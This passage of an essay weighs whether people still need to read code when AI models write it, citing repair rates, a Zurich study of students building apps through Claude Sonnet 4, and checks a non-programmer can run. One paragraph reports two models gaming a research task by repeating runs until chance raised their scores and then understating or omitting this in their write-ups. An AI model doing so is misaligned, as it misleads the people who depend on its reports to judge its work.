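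Beginners' programs are much easier to repair than security flaws. Farrag found that 93% of the models' fixes for faulty programs passed the tests, though the figure fell to 85% on the problems with the most thorough tests. The trouble with security repairs is therefore good evidence that expert readers are still valuable, but weaker evidence that every learner must become an expert reader.

People who don't read code also depend on a model's account of its own work, which can be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a better way to train language models. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Records of their work show that both recognised this would inflate their results. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and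 Sol left them out. Researchers had to check every result.

This was a very hard research task, and a model may be less likely to exaggerate when a beginner's program works. But a report that all the tests passed is useful only if someone can check which tests ran and how many attempts the model made.

### Students who never saw the code

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Sverrir Thorgeirsson, Theo Weidmann and Zhendong Su tested whether people who had learned more computer science have an advantage even when nobody can see the code. Such an advantage would suggest that reading code isn't the only reason to study the subject.

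One hundred university students in Zurich took part. About half studied engineering or technology, and all had completed an introductory computer science course, had used language models for programming and spoke English well. The students built three small web applications by sending requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They could see and use the applications but not the code. One task was to copy an existing application, such as a meal planner, and another was to add features to one. In the third, the students copied an application with deliberately meaningless labels, so that the model couldn't guess its purpose from a phrase like "meal planner".

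The students also took a 12-question computer science test, wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert, and answered 16 general reasoning questions. The table shows how closely the computer science and essay scores were related to the quality of the applications.

| | Correlation with vibe-coding score | After accounting for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science test | 0.39 | 0.28 |
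| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 (could be chance) |

The computer science score alone accounted for 15% of the variation in the students' results, and the two scores together accounted for 21%, so most of the variation came from something else.

Students with better computer science scores couldn't have gained their advantage by reading or editing the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest these students may be better at breaking a problem into parts, or know more precise words for what they want. Clear writing seems to help in a similar way, since students who wrote better essays also tended to write better prompts, and students with better prompts tended to make better applications.

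But the correlation doesn't show that teaching people programming would make them better vibe coders. Nobody assigned students at random to learn more or less computer science. Those who did well on the test may have been more careful or more interested in software to begin with, and either trait could help them make a good application.

Accounting for general reasoning removes only part of this problem, because a 16-question test measures reasoning imprecisely. By a rough calculation from the test's published reliability, a perfect measure would reduce the correlation for computer science further, from 0.28 to about 0.20.

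Among the same students, those who used language models more often did worse at vibe coding, with a correlation of −0.26. Such correlations need cautious interpretation. Practice might have made these students worse, but it is at least as likely that students who find it hard to express themselves use a model more often.

An experiment could settle the question for programming. Researchers would randomly assign half of a group of beginners to a programming course and the other half to an equally long course in writing specifications and testing software, then have everyone build applications with the code hidden. If the programming group did better, that would be a good reason to keep teaching programming even if AI reviewers became nearly perfect. The group should include people who have never programmed, since everyone in the Zurich study had already taken a course.

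### What someone who can't read code can check

The head teacher can find out that her average is wrong without knowing any Python. She can invent a school with two classes, one with a single pupil who scored 100 and the other with 99 pupils who all scored 0. The program returns 50, which is obviously too high for a school where almost every pupil scored 0. She can check the program this way whenever she knows roughly what the answer should be.

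She is also the best judge of the program's purpose and consequences. She knows that the school wants to help individual pupils rather than whole classes, and she knows who would go without lessons if the average came out too high. A programmer who reviewed every line but knew nothing about the lessons might well approve the program.

An AI reviewer can help a novice check more of a program if it gives her an example to try. Claude Haiku, one of the models that Farrag tested, rejected a program for finding the largest number that divides two others exactly. It explained that with 35 and 21 the program would keep repeating the same step. A novice who can't read the program can run it with those numbers and see that it never returns the answer, 7, so she doesn't have to trust the reviewer's judgement.

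She can test the tests in a similar way, by having the model break the program on purpose and confirming that it now gives wrong answers. If all the tests still pass, they are useless. This check would have exposed the tests that never ran in the earlier study of AI reviewers.

She will find it much harder to check anything that doesn't show in the results. A program that puts pupils' marks where any stranger can download them displays the same average as one that keeps them private. She also can't test for a rare failure she has never thought of, or find the line that causes a fault. She can ask a model about all of these, and a strong model may be a better security reviewer than any colleague she could find. But if two models give opposite answers about whether the marks are safe, she may have no way to tell which is right.

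How much this matters depends on what she does with the program. If she runs it on her own computer to average the marks of two classes, she can check the answer with a calculator. Before she puts pupils' names and marks online, she needs someone who can judge what the AI reviewers report.
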